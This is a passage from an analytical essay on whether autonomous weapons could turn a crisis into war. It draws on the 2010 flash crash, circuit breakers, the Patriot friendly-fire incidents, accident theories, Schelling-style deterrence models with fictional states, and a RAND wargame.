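High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly and seldom hold many contracts for long, at first bought much of what the fund sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, but they traded nearly 140,000 in all. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although the market had probably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. Other buyers then became scarce, and the high-frequency firms began to pass the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds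 after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grew by only about 200. The price fell by 1.7 per cent in those 14 seconds, and by more than 5 per cent in the four and a half minutes after 2:41.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, well into the recovery. The pause had therefore stopped the self-reinforcing fall in price without anyone switching off the program that had contributed to it.

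The futures industry body FIA explains how the pause works as a safeguard in its *Special Report CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee*. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next investor's order. During the pause, the exchange accepts new orders and matches them with the waiting stop-loss orders, which gives buyers time to arrive. On 6 May, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders in the market remained much lower than before.

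Individual shares had a separate crisis at about the same time. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Pausing was a sensible precaution for one firm, but so many paused at once that the buyers disappeared. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Several told the regulators that they had feared some catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices had recovered by 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60 per cent or more away from their 2:40 levels.

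The case is good evidence for premise 3, because people were supervising these programs and had the authority to stop them, but the worst of the fall in the E-mini was over before they could have worked out what was happening. It also supports premise 2, because the fund had made a sale of this size before without such a result. That time, it combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. As in the Amazon pricing spiral, each program in this case followed its own rule correctly, but the spiral took minutes instead of weeks.

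### Accident or manipulation?

Researchers and officials have disagreed about the cause of the flash crash of 6 May 2010 ever since. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used exchange records that identify the account behind every trade, and found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. When only a few contracts were left at the best available price, these firms tended to take them just before the price moved, so slower traders had to accept a worse price. On a calm day this costs slower traders a little money, but on 6 May it sped up a fall in price that had already begun.

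The regulators' report attributed the crash to an ordinary, if aggressive, sale rather than to manipulation. Drum (2010), in *What Caused Flash Crash*, did not find this reassuring, since regulators can at least try to police manipulation. In April 2015, however, the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with using trading algorithms to manipulate the market. Scharre quotes the CFTC's head of enforcement, who held the trader "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that was one of the conditions for the crash. Scharre thinks that several causes probably combined and that, whichever account is right, automated trading at least made the crash worse.

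Which explanation is right matters to weapon designers. If the crash was an accident, automated weapons could also escalate by accident, even when both governments want peace. If someone provoked it, a person who understands how the programs react could start a spiral on purpose. A group that wanted a war between Averna and Brell could send a decoy boat into the strait to make the navies' software escalate. Limiting how strongly each side's boats respond would help in either case. Keeping the software secret would help only against deliberate provocation, and it would make an accident harder to foresee.

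### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), by the law firm Sidley, summarizes the American rules. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the market falls by 7 per cent, for another 15 minutes at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. The two shorter halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. Individual shares have narrower limits, which depend on their average price over the previous five minutes. The fall of May 2010 would have crossed the 7 per cent threshold.

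Market-wide halts were triggered in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group reviewed them and concluded that they had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. The problem differed from the one in 2010 because investors were reacting to the pandemic, not just to one another's software. Short pauses may suit a spiral caused by software better than a fall caused by bad news. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee that advised regulators after the 2010 crash thought that a five-second pause had been enough on 6 May but might be too short if a major news event moved the market. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more use of short pauses, each followed by a coordinated reopening so that traders do not race one another again when the pause ends.

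Circuit breakers have not ended sudden price falls. Scharre reported in 2016 that a handful still tripped on an average trading day, and that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. The exchanges have accepted that they cannot predict every bad interaction and have made it easier to interrupt one. An armed force could do the same with its own weapons, but it would have to tolerate false alarms, and a weapon that stops at the wrong moment may be destroyed.

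### Failures on one side

A machine can also do great damage quickly without any unusual behaviour by a rival's machine. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. It had installed new software but missed one of its servers, where obsolete code began to send out unintended orders. The fault was in the firm's own system, so the case is weak evidence for premise 2. It bears more directly on premise 3, because Knight's staff took that long to stop the losses even though they had full access to their machines and nobody was jamming their links.

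### The Patriot shoot-downs

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre describes both incidents, drawing on Army researchers and a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

The first friendly aircraft shot down was a British Tornado, in late March. The Patriot's software misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, which the battery was allowed to shoot down. Friendly aircraft carry an electronic system that identifies them to their own side's radars. This should have corrected the mistake, but it performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, but the operator trusted the software's classification and approved the shot, and the missile killed the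 crew. The Army later criticized the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question".

A day later, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar, but nobody died. Of these cases, this one comes closest to two weapons reacting to each other, although one of them had a pilot. A radar lock can be the last step before a missile launch, and the pilot could not know what the battery would do next. He and the battery's crew served the same country and ultimately answered to the same commanders, an advantage Averna and Brell could not count on.

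After the loss of the Tornado, the Patriots stayed on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April one battery showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The false track probably came from electromagnetic interference, possibly because units in the field were using their radars in a non-standard arrangement. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but it was in automatic-fire mode, so it fired as soon as it was ready. The operator either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. The Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. Army investigators could not explain why it hit that aircraft, although its seeker may have picked up the fighter because it was nearby.

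The Army had put the batteries on standby as a safety measure, and the second accident happened while a crew was taking one off standby. In a crisis, governments are also likely to change their weapons' settings in response to the latest scare, and their crews will have had less practice with the new settings.

### Few errors, many chances

The Patriot's error rate depends heavily on what the errors are divided by. The batteries fired in 11 engagements, so two mistakes make 18 per cent, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and two losses in 41,000 is about one in 20,500. The task force estimated that, with 60 batteries in the field, a Patriot could have observed a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions. If there were two million, the system made a fatal error on one in a million.

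That last figure may be good by engineering standards, but three people still died. A rare error becomes likely when there are enough opportunities for it, as in the earlier example of an unintended shot in the strait. The first figure matters more to the other side in a crisis, because it concerns the shots that were actually fired. In Iraq, the batteries had real missiles to shoot at. In a confrontation where neither government has ordered an attack, there are no real attacks to repel, so every automatic shot at a supposed attacker is a mistake. Even if Averna's boats were a hundred times more accurate than the Patriots, every shot they fired in self-defence before the war began would still be a mistake.

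The operators prevented neither shoot-down, and one of them approved the first. But they could see that something had gone wrong and stop firing, which kept the same fault from destroying more aircraft. Scharre thinks that if the Patriots had been fully autonomous, the strange sequence behind the loss of the F/A-18 would probably not have recurred, but the more ordinary conditions behind the loss of the Tornado could well have. In training, Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. Scharre's view is a judgement, but the F-16 incident a day after the Tornado was lost makes it plausible.

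Human intervention can fail as well. In 2009 the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft was flying normally, and the pilots recognized within eleven seconds that they had lost their speed readings. They then made a series of errors that stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. The crew never formed an accurate picture of what the machine was doing, which a supervisor needs when taking over from a machine at short notice.

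### Are such accidents inevitable?

Two schools of thought about industrial safety give different answers. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that some systems will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw, even if competent people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often.

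His textbook case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down. A relief valve then opened to let out steam, as it should, but it stuck open and its warning light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. A third of the water in the core escaped through the open valve. No one died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion.

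High-reliability theory holds that disciplined organisations can run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. They train constantly, report small errors before they become large ones, keep backups and let junior staff stop an operation that looks unsafe. Flight deck crews on aircraft carriers are a standard example. Software teams can work to similar standards. According to Scharre, NASA eliminated all known errors in the space shuttle's code, but it used large teams to check only about 500,000 lines. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. At the best rates he cites for rigorously tested software, 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines, 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

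Most of those errors would never matter, but a single one could affect every aircraft of the same type. A mistake by one carrier's flight-deck crew would not spread to the rest of the fleet in this way. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, the onboard computers failed on all of them. The line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

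*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a third explanation, attributing much of the problem to how armed forces buy software. If developers hear from the troops only at the final stage of testing, it is too late to change the basic design. The troops may then receive a system with a confusing display, or with a weakness that appears only in the field and is hard to correct. The second Patriot accident fits this explanation well, because a crew did not realise that "ready" meant "fire". The faulty identification system fits it less well, because exercises had exposed the problem and the Army had not acted on it. High-reliability theorists would expect a disciplined organisation to take such a warning seriously.

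A 2020 thesis by the former Army Ranger who wrote the Patriot account tested normal accident theory and high-reliability theory against more than 25 military and civilian cases of complex systems. The cases included the long American experience with the Patriot and with the US Navy's Aegis system, which has a good safety record despite the USS Vincennes incident. Both are automated air-defence weapons, so automation alone cannot explain why Aegis has done better. Training and routine seem to matter a great deal.

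He nevertheless concluded that armed forces were highly unlikely to reach this standard with fully autonomous weapons. Armed forces cannot practise every day under realistic wartime conditions. They also face an enemy who is trying to make the weapons fail, whereas everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely. And a fully autonomous weapon has no person to use judgement when something new happens, and that human judgement was part of what made the disciplined organisations reliable.

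The evidence for this conclusion is good but indirect. Normal accident theory is difficult to refute because it predicts an accident eventually but gives no date, so a long safe period does not count against it. High-reliability theory is difficult to refute because, after any accident, its supporters can argue that the organisation was not disciplined enough. The thesis partly avoids these problems by asking which conditions make a good record possible and whether autonomous weapons would meet them. It is hard to see how they could meet the first condition, because a navy can drill its own crews until they make almost no mistakes but cannot rehearse with a rival's secret software.

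### No one to halt both sides

The largest difference between markets and war is that an exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it. Its five-second pause in 2010 applied to every trader in the E-mini, so no firm had to trust its competitors to stop, and none lost an advantage by stopping. The exchanges could also undo the worst trades afterwards. As Scharre points out, war has no arbiter who can call "time out", so armed forces will have to build their own fail-safes.

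Either side could still pause alone. In the model of the two boats, if one boat stops responding, its multiplier and the product both become zero, so the disturbance dies out at once, whatever the other boat's multiplier is. But the model assumes that each boat responds only to the other's moves. A real Brellian boat might treat a motionless opponent as an easy target, and an admiral who feared this would be reluctant to let her boats stop first. The share-trading firms in 2010 risked only money by leaving the market for a few minutes, and prices had mostly recovered within a quarter of an hour. If a patrol craft is sunk, the loss is permanent, and its government has to decide how to respond.

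## How unpredicted behaviour could turn a crisis into a war

Premise 4 is that a government will treat an unintended clash as a deliberate attack, or will attack first because it fears being attacked. No government is known to have done either of these things because of autonomous weapons, so the case for this premise is mostly theory, much of it from the Cold War.

### Attacking out of fear

In 1960 the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may think the other is about to shoot, and each knows the other may think the same of him. One of them may therefore fire in what he regards as self-defence. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

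A small model shows when that fear leads to war. Suppose Averna must decide tonight whether to attack Brell's forces or wait. If it attacks first, it loses 60, in units that combine lives, ships and money. If it waits and Brell attacks, it loses 100. If it waits and Brell does nothing, it loses nothing. When Averna believes that the chance of a Brellian attack is *p*, waiting costs it 100*p* on average. Attacking first therefore looks better if

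*p* > (loss from striking first) ÷ (loss from being struck first)

With these numbers the threshold is 60 ÷ 100, or 0.6, so Averna would wait even if it thought the chance of an attack was 0.5. Now suppose that swarms make a first strike more effective, so that Averna would lose only 30 by striking first. The threshold falls to 0.3. Averna would now start a war at a level of suspicion that it used to tolerate, even though it is no more aggressive than before and has no new reason to distrust Brell.

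Crisis stability, in this model, means that each government's *p* stays below its threshold.

Altmann and Sauer give three reasons to expect that swarms would make attacking first more attractive. Uncrewed weapons spare the attacker's soldiers, which makes an attack less politically damaging, especially in a democracy. Small drones can also be cheap enough to be expendable. And a swarm can come from many directions at once, which makes it hard to stop. Small drones have little power on board and carry a few hundred grams of explosive at most, but larger aircraft can bring them close to a target, and a few hundred grams are enough to kill a leader or wreck an antenna. Altmann and Sauer concede that armed forces do not necessarily use a weapon more because it is cheap, and their argument depends on the three reasons combined.

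If the difficulty of stopping a swarm also raises Averna's loss from being struck first to 150, the threshold falls further, to 0.2.

### What unpredictability adds

A perfectly predictable swarm would lower the threshold just as much. Unpredictability matters because it can raise *p*, the believed chance of being attacked.

Suppose Averna's analysts see a 10 per cent chance that Brell's leaders have already decided on war and, if they have not, a 15 per cent chance that they will attack anyway out of fear of Averna. Together these make *p* about 0.24. Now suppose there are also autonomous boats in the strait. If neither of the first two events happens, the analysts see a 10 per cent chance that the boats will start a battle by themselves and that Brell will then join in with its full force. The chance that none of the three happens is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.69, so *p* rises to 0.31.

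| | Without the boats (*p* = 0.24) | With the boats (*p* = 0.31) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.6 | Averna waits | Averna waits |
| Threshold 0.3 | Averna waits | Averna attacks |

In this example, neither the lower threshold nor the higher fear is enough to cause a war, but the two together are. Brell's analysts can make the same calculation. If they conclude that Averna is now closer to attacking, Brell has more reason to attack out of fear, and Averna's figure of 15 per cent is too low. Raising it to 20 per cent brings *p* to 0.35, which gives Brell still more reason to fear an attack.

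Unpredictability can also have the opposite effect, because Averna cannot be sure of its own swarm either. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that its surprise attack goes wrong. Averna would then face Brell's full response with its best weapons gone, for a loss of 120. Its average loss from striking first is two-thirds of 30 plus one-third of 120, or 60, which brings the threshold back to 0.6. A government that distrusts its own weapons as much as it fears the enemy's may well decide not to strike first.

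However, governments may trust their own weapons too much. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that when a technology is new, people often believe it works better than it does. Averna's admirals might then put the chance of failure at one in twenty, which gives a threshold of about 0.35, and learn the true figure only by attacking.

The model leaves out Averna's options besides attacking or waiting, such as pulling its boats back or telephoning Brell. Averna could also wait until tomorrow and decide with better information, which makes waiting worth more than the model implies. If Brell has forces that would survive a surprise attack and hit back hard, swarms do not bring Averna's loss anywhere near 30. Between two states with secure nuclear forces, striking first is almost as bad as being struck, so the threshold is close to 1. On the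 other hand, waiting is worth less if Averna expects to lose the strait by doing so. Also, no cabinet knows *p* precisely. The model shows what makes a first strike tempting, but not how often governments would give in to the temptation.

### Two swarms and a false alarm

A war could also begin with the weapons themselves. Altmann and Sauer describe a severe political crisis in which two states have deployed swarms close together. One swarm's software detects what looks like an attack and has a fraction of a second to react. It may evade, or it may shoot back because it will otherwise lose its chance to shoot at all. The other swarm reacts in turn, and the crisis becomes a war. They argue for some of these steps and simply assume others:

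| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The two states place their swarms close together | Assumed, as the setting |
| Software must react without waiting for a person | Argued: seconds of signal delay and minutes of thought could lose the swarm |
| The software takes something harmless for an attack | Argued by analogy with false alarms in nuclear warning systems |
| It shoots back instead of evading | Assumed to be possible |
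| The exchange grows in ways nobody foresaw | Argued: no one can test it beforehand, and pricing and trading programs have done similar things |
| The governments go to war | Assumed to be possible |

The false sign of attack is plausible. Altmann and Sauer suggest it could come from sunlight that the software mistakes for a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side or a malfunction, and automated systems have made worse errors. The close deployment is also plausible, since navies in a crisis often want to shadow the other side's ships or block their way.

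The swarm is less certain to shoot back, because that depends on a rule its owner wrote beforehand, and the owner could have told it to scatter instead. Altmann and Sauer say that delay could mean defeat, which is a good reason to shoot if the swarm is the only defence of something valuable. But they also expect swarms to be cheap and disposable, and a government can accept losing such weapons. The pressure to use a swarm before losing it should be greatest when its owner cannot quickly replace it.

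The largest step is the last one, from a clash between swarms to a war between states. Two swarms could destroy each other in seconds, but their governments would then have to decide how to respond. The strategist Herman Kahn pictured conflict as a ladder whose rungs lead from a disagreement below the level of crisis up to all-out war, and The Forge, an Australian defence website, uses his ladder to study autonomous and automated weapons. In Altmann and Sauer's scenario, the fighting between swarms escalates several rungs before any leader can see what is happening, but it need not escalate to all-out war. The machines could take the war further without a decision by ministers only if they had permission to attack other targets, such as ports and crewed warships, or if other autonomous weapons joined in.

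Some writers expect armed forces to give that permission eventually. Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" and Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning fighting too fast for people to control. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) warns that people might then lose control over escalation, even if competition had made it seem necessary to hand decisions to machines. CNAS presents this as a hypothesis about where warfare could go, and much of the writing on the subject is also hypothetical. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, complained that scholars had largely neglected the effect of autonomous weapons on crises, and he too constructed scenarios, five in all, involving the United States and an adversary.

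### Would ministers believe it was an accident?

A clash gives ministers new evidence about the other side's intentions. The more often such clashes happen by accident, the less this one should alarm them.

Suppose Averna's ministers think there is a 10 per cent chance that Brell has ordered an attack today. A clash between the boats is 90 per cent likely if Brell has ordered one, and 2 per cent likely, by accident, if it has not. News of a clash should then raise the ministers' estimate of an ordered attack from 10 to 83 per cent. But if the chance of an accidental clash were 20 per cent, the same news should raise their estimate only to 33 per cent, because an accident would be the more likely explanation.

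This counts against the first half of premise 4, at least in its simplest form. Ministers who know the boats are unreliable have good reason to treat a clash as an accident. With a threshold of 0.6, Averna would go to war after a clash between reliable boats but not after one between unreliable boats. With a threshold of 0.3, it would go to war in both cases, and the unreliable boats would clash by accident ten times as often.

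The danger is greatest when a weapon is less reliable than ministers think. If the boats clash by accident on 20 per cent of days but ministers believe the figure is 2 per cent, they will see many clashes and take each one for an attack. Secret software and the early enthusiasm that Horowitz describes both make ministers more likely to overestimate reliability. A government is also more likely to accept that its own boat malfunctioned than that the other side's did, because it can examine its own boat's records.

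Time pressure also affects judgement. Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and expects the speed of AI-driven warfare to push leaders towards the fast kind. The sum above takes a minute on paper, but to do it ministers must consider how often harmless things look like attacks. People in a hurry are likely to skip that question and ask only whether the event in front of them looks like an attack.

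### How autonomous weapons could calm a crisis

The 2020 thesis that tested the two theories of accidents lists nine ways fully autonomous weapons could affect stability, four helpful and five harmful. It gives most weight to whether the weapons increase or decrease human control. If they act as intended in realistic conditions, they improve stability by giving political leaders more control over their forces. If they behave unexpectedly, they can start a fight that no leader wanted, or make one harder to end. The thesis predicts the second outcome, based on its reasoning about accidents. But the argument for the first is serious and might reasonably persuade a government.

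Leaders have never fully controlled their own forces. Averna's president may want nobody to fire unless Brell has already hit something. If she sends forty crewed patrol craft, forty captains will interpret that order, some of them tired or frightened. If each has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it during the month, the chance that at least one does so is about 33 per cent. If she instead sends forty autonomous boats with the same program, she can have her wishes written into the software and checked. If the programmers have the same 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong, the chance of any breach falls to 1 per cent.

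However, the average number of boats that break the rule is 0.4 in both cases, because a mistake in the program affects all forty at once. The president has exchanged a large chance of one bad shot for a small chance of forty. This may be a good exchange in a crisis, since a single shot can start a war. It is a bad one if two governments can usually explain away a single shot but not a battle. The exchange also depends on the programmers being as good as the captains, even though the programmers have to foresee situations that the captains would see for themselves.

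A boat without a crew can also follow stricter orders than a captain could accept, such as holding its fire until a missile hits it. Horowitz adds that tired, angry or poorly trained people make many errors in war, and that algorithms could prevent some of them. He also thinks algorithms could recognize a missile launch sooner, giving a leader more time to decide how to respond.

When weapons have no crews, governments have fewer deaths to respond to. If Brell sinks an uncrewed boat, Averna's president can protest and demand compensation, but if the attack kills thirty sailors, her parliament will also want to know how she plans to respond. On this view, uncrewed weapons give states more ways to confront each other at a low level without having to escalate.

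But the same fact can make leaders more willing to use force. Altmann and Sauer quote Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, who said that drones make it easier for states to use deadly force on other states' territory. Averna might send boats where it would never have sent sailors, and Brell might sink them more readily. Incidents could then become more frequent but less serious, and it is unclear from theory alone which effect is larger.

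### A threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling also explained how a danger that nobody fully controls can prevent a war. A threat to start a disastrous war on purpose is hard to believe, because the government that makes it would suffer too. It is easier to believe that a government will take a step that might lead to war even if nobody wants one. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

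Averna could use autonomous boats to make such a threat. Suppose that taking the strait is worth 15 to Brell and that each side would lose 1,000 in a full war. Brell does not believe that Averna's president would choose to lose 1,000 over a strait. But if entering the strait brings a 2 per cent chance that Averna's boats will start a war, Brell's average loss from war is 20, which is more than the strait is worth, so it stays out. The president does not have to convince Brell that she would choose to fight, because the boats could start a war without her choosing it.

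The boats' unpredictability could even help to deter an advance. A government that knows exactly where the other side will start shooting can go right up to that point, so Brell might take the strait a mile at a time without ever drawing fire. If neither Brell nor Averna knows quite where the boats will start shooting, Brell risks being fired on with every mile it advances.

Whether Brell is deterred depends on its own estimate of the chance of war, which may be lower than the real chance. If Brell's analysts put the chance at 1 per cent, the expected loss from entering is only 10, so Brell enters, even though the real chance may be 5 per cent. Averna cannot easily correct the estimate, because it keeps the software secret and cannot predict how the encounter would go.

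To deter Brell, the danger must also depend on what Brell does. A boat that can mistake a fishing manoeuvre for an attack is dangerous even when Brell stays out of the strait. If the chance of war is 2 per cent when Brell enters and 1 per cent when it stays out, entering adds 1 percentage point, or an average loss of 10, which is less than the 15 Brell stands to gain. Averna would then run a daily risk of war without deterring Brell.

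The Soviet Union took automation for deterrence much further, although with nuclear weapons. Horowitz describes Perimeter, a Cold War system meant to ensure retaliation. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to strike the United States. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In principle, Perimeter was dangerous only if the United States attacked, whereas a swarm patrolling during a crisis is meant to react to much smaller signs.

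Schelling's threat also has to end once it has worked. If Brell backs down, Averna must be able to remove the danger by calling the boats back. The less control Averna has over the boats, the more frightening they are, but the harder it is to reward Brell for leaving.

### Will governments hold back?

If uncontrollable weapons are this dangerous, governments might not deploy them. Horowitz, who has studied the question for years, objects in his 2026 article that many predictions of disaster require states to act against their own obvious interests. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes a talk in which he used military history and older security research to examine how autonomous weapons would affect arms races, deterrence and crises.

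He argues that armed forces want their weapons to work, and that a weapon with large safety flaws does not work well. They test new systems strictly, and in the United States the difficulty of validating AI is a major obstacle to its adoption. They also like to have full control over their weapons. Political leaders avoid limiting their own options because they want to decide for themselves how far a conflict goes. They would find little appeal in a threat that leaves that decision to an autonomous boat.

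There are precedents for militaries distrusting technology that works. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked, which probably made their armies less effective. In a survey from almost a decade ago, soldiers who needed air support preferred aircraft with a pilot on board, even when a drone could do the same job. Horowitz calls this a trust gap, in which people trust a technology less than it deserves. He says it tends to follow an early period of overconfidence, and that experience eventually makes expectations realistic.

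The argument is most convincing for nuclear weapons, where Horowitz mainly applies it, because a government will take great care over a machine that could destroy a city. It may take less care over a boat with four rounds. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Horowitz saw "some risk" in greater automation of early warning but potentially a "large risk" to crisis stability from autonomy in conventional forces. Fighting at machine speed lets a country win faster but can also make the country lose faster, and a government that expects to lose quickly has less reason to wait.

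His three periods also fit this problem badly. An armed force learns how far to trust a system by using it. It can use its own boats every day, but it gets almost no experience of them fighting a rival's boats, so overconfidence about such a battle could last much longer than overconfidence about the boats themselves. An early accident might correct that overconfidence, but in a crisis everyone is trying to avoid such an accident.

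Some governments also have more reason than others to accept the risk. Horowitz expects automation to be more tempting to states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive an attack, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. Autocrats may like robots because they would not join a coup, and because a small group of loyalists could run a large force from a command post. These arguments concern nuclear forces and robots in general, but they suggest that restraint will be uneven. States that feel secure are likely to show the most restraint, but governments do not feel secure in a crisis.

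### From a clash at sea to nuclear danger

If Averna and Brell both had nuclear weapons, a clash between their boats could create nuclear danger even if neither country had connected its boats to those weapons. Britain, China, France and the United States have said that they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons, but those promises do not remove this danger because it begins with conventional forces. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, draws on Cold War thinking to examine how AI in advanced conventional weapons could affect the danger. Horowitz lists a June 2025 study by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, among a growing number of works on AI and nuclear escalation, but he finds that there is still too little evidence for an empirical conclusion.

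Conventional weapons can threaten nuclear forces directly. Altmann and Sauer point out that swarms could attack missile launchers and command systems, or vulnerable parts such as antennas and air intakes. Even if the attacker had little confidence that this would disarm its opponent, Altmann and Sauer think the mere possibility would make both sides more nervous.

Horowitz doubts that such an attack would work. To destroy missiles on mobile launchers, an attacker has to find all of them at the same time across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they move. Nuclear submarines are even harder to destroy. Underwater drones have little room for batteries and sensors, and water limits communication, so following a submarine continuously is very difficult. Even if a swarm has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of twenty launchers, and the chances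 are independent, it destroys all twenty only about 12 per cent of the time, and on average two survive.

An attacker should find those odds terrible, because two surviving missiles could destroy two cities. The owner of the launchers may find them terrible too, because it expects to lose eighteen launchers, which raises its loss from being struck first in the first-strike model. Horowitz notes that national behaviour depends more on perception than on reality, so a swarm that could not disarm anyone might still frighten a government into putting its missiles on higher alert.

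Nuclear and conventional forces can also share radars and communications. Autonomy adds a specific risk when they do, because the operator does not choose the individual target. Averna might release drones against any radar of a certain model along Brell's coast to blind its air defences. If one of those radars also watches for nuclear missiles, Brell loses part of its nuclear warning and may think that Averna is preparing a nuclear strike. This would be inadvertent escalation, and both the weapon and its operator would have worked as planned. Horowitz thinks shared command systems complicate his more reassuring argument, because they put nuclear forces at risk even in a conventional war.

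A quick defeat could be dangerous too. Horowitz describes the fear that a country might lose a conventional war so fast that its leaders had no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. To guard against this, a government might plan to launch as soon as it received warning of an attack, or authorize commanders in advance to launch without asking. Either policy makes a mistake harder to stop. The Arms Control Association's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020) adds that some major powers envisage in their policies using smaller, "tactical" nuclear weapons against an overwhelming non-nuclear attack. Leaders whose forces were defeated by a swarm in an afternoon might believe they faced such an attack.

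Horowitz replies that states with nuclear weapons have always planned for conventional defeat, often assuming great stress and little time. Rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence, and a government that was sure its missiles would survive could still take time to think. But this reply depends on the government being sure, and swarms that appeared to threaten the missiles would make it less sure just as it was being defeated.

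A clash could also make a false nuclear alarm more convincing. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed an incoming American attack, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to do the same, even though its makers, lacking data on real attacks, would have had to train it on simulated ones. The officer would also be less likely to suspect a false alarm an hour after two swarms had destroyed each other in the strait than on an ordinary night, when a nuclear attack out of nowhere is hard to believe.

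## How people and AI models respond in wargames, experiments and incidents

The evidence on premise 4 comes from substitutes for a real clash between autonomous weapons. Researchers have put officers and officials into fictional crises, surveyed the public and had AI models play governments. In real confrontations, armed forces have also lost drones to rivals or killed people with the help of automated systems. People tend to respond mildly to the loss of a machine, which counts against premise 4, but they are less restrained once someone dies.

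### The RAND wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the American research organization RAND, describes a wargame set in a future where the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against a China that dominates East Asia, and all sides have AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate just as fast.

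In an account of the game by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. The attack did little harm because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on Laoshi. The United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their warships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

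China next tried a blockade. Its AI sent one destroyer to close one Japanese port, which the American side found baffling, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed, autonomous aircraft. The allies decided China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

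These were the first deaths in the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. China then declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued. Yuna Wong, the report's first author, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other and nobody would care. She said it "was a different game" once people had been killed.

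The allies sank the submarine deliberately, so no machine error caused the most important step. But one of RAND's findings was that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said that the machines had escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. Neither RAND's summary nor the Japanese account ties this finding to a particular move. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation emphasizes that the Americans did not understand the blockade and that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft seemed a small step. Both problems can arise without great speed, since a blockade that lasts for days can be just as hard to understand. The game therefore supports premise 4 more than premise 3, which concerns how fast a clash grows.

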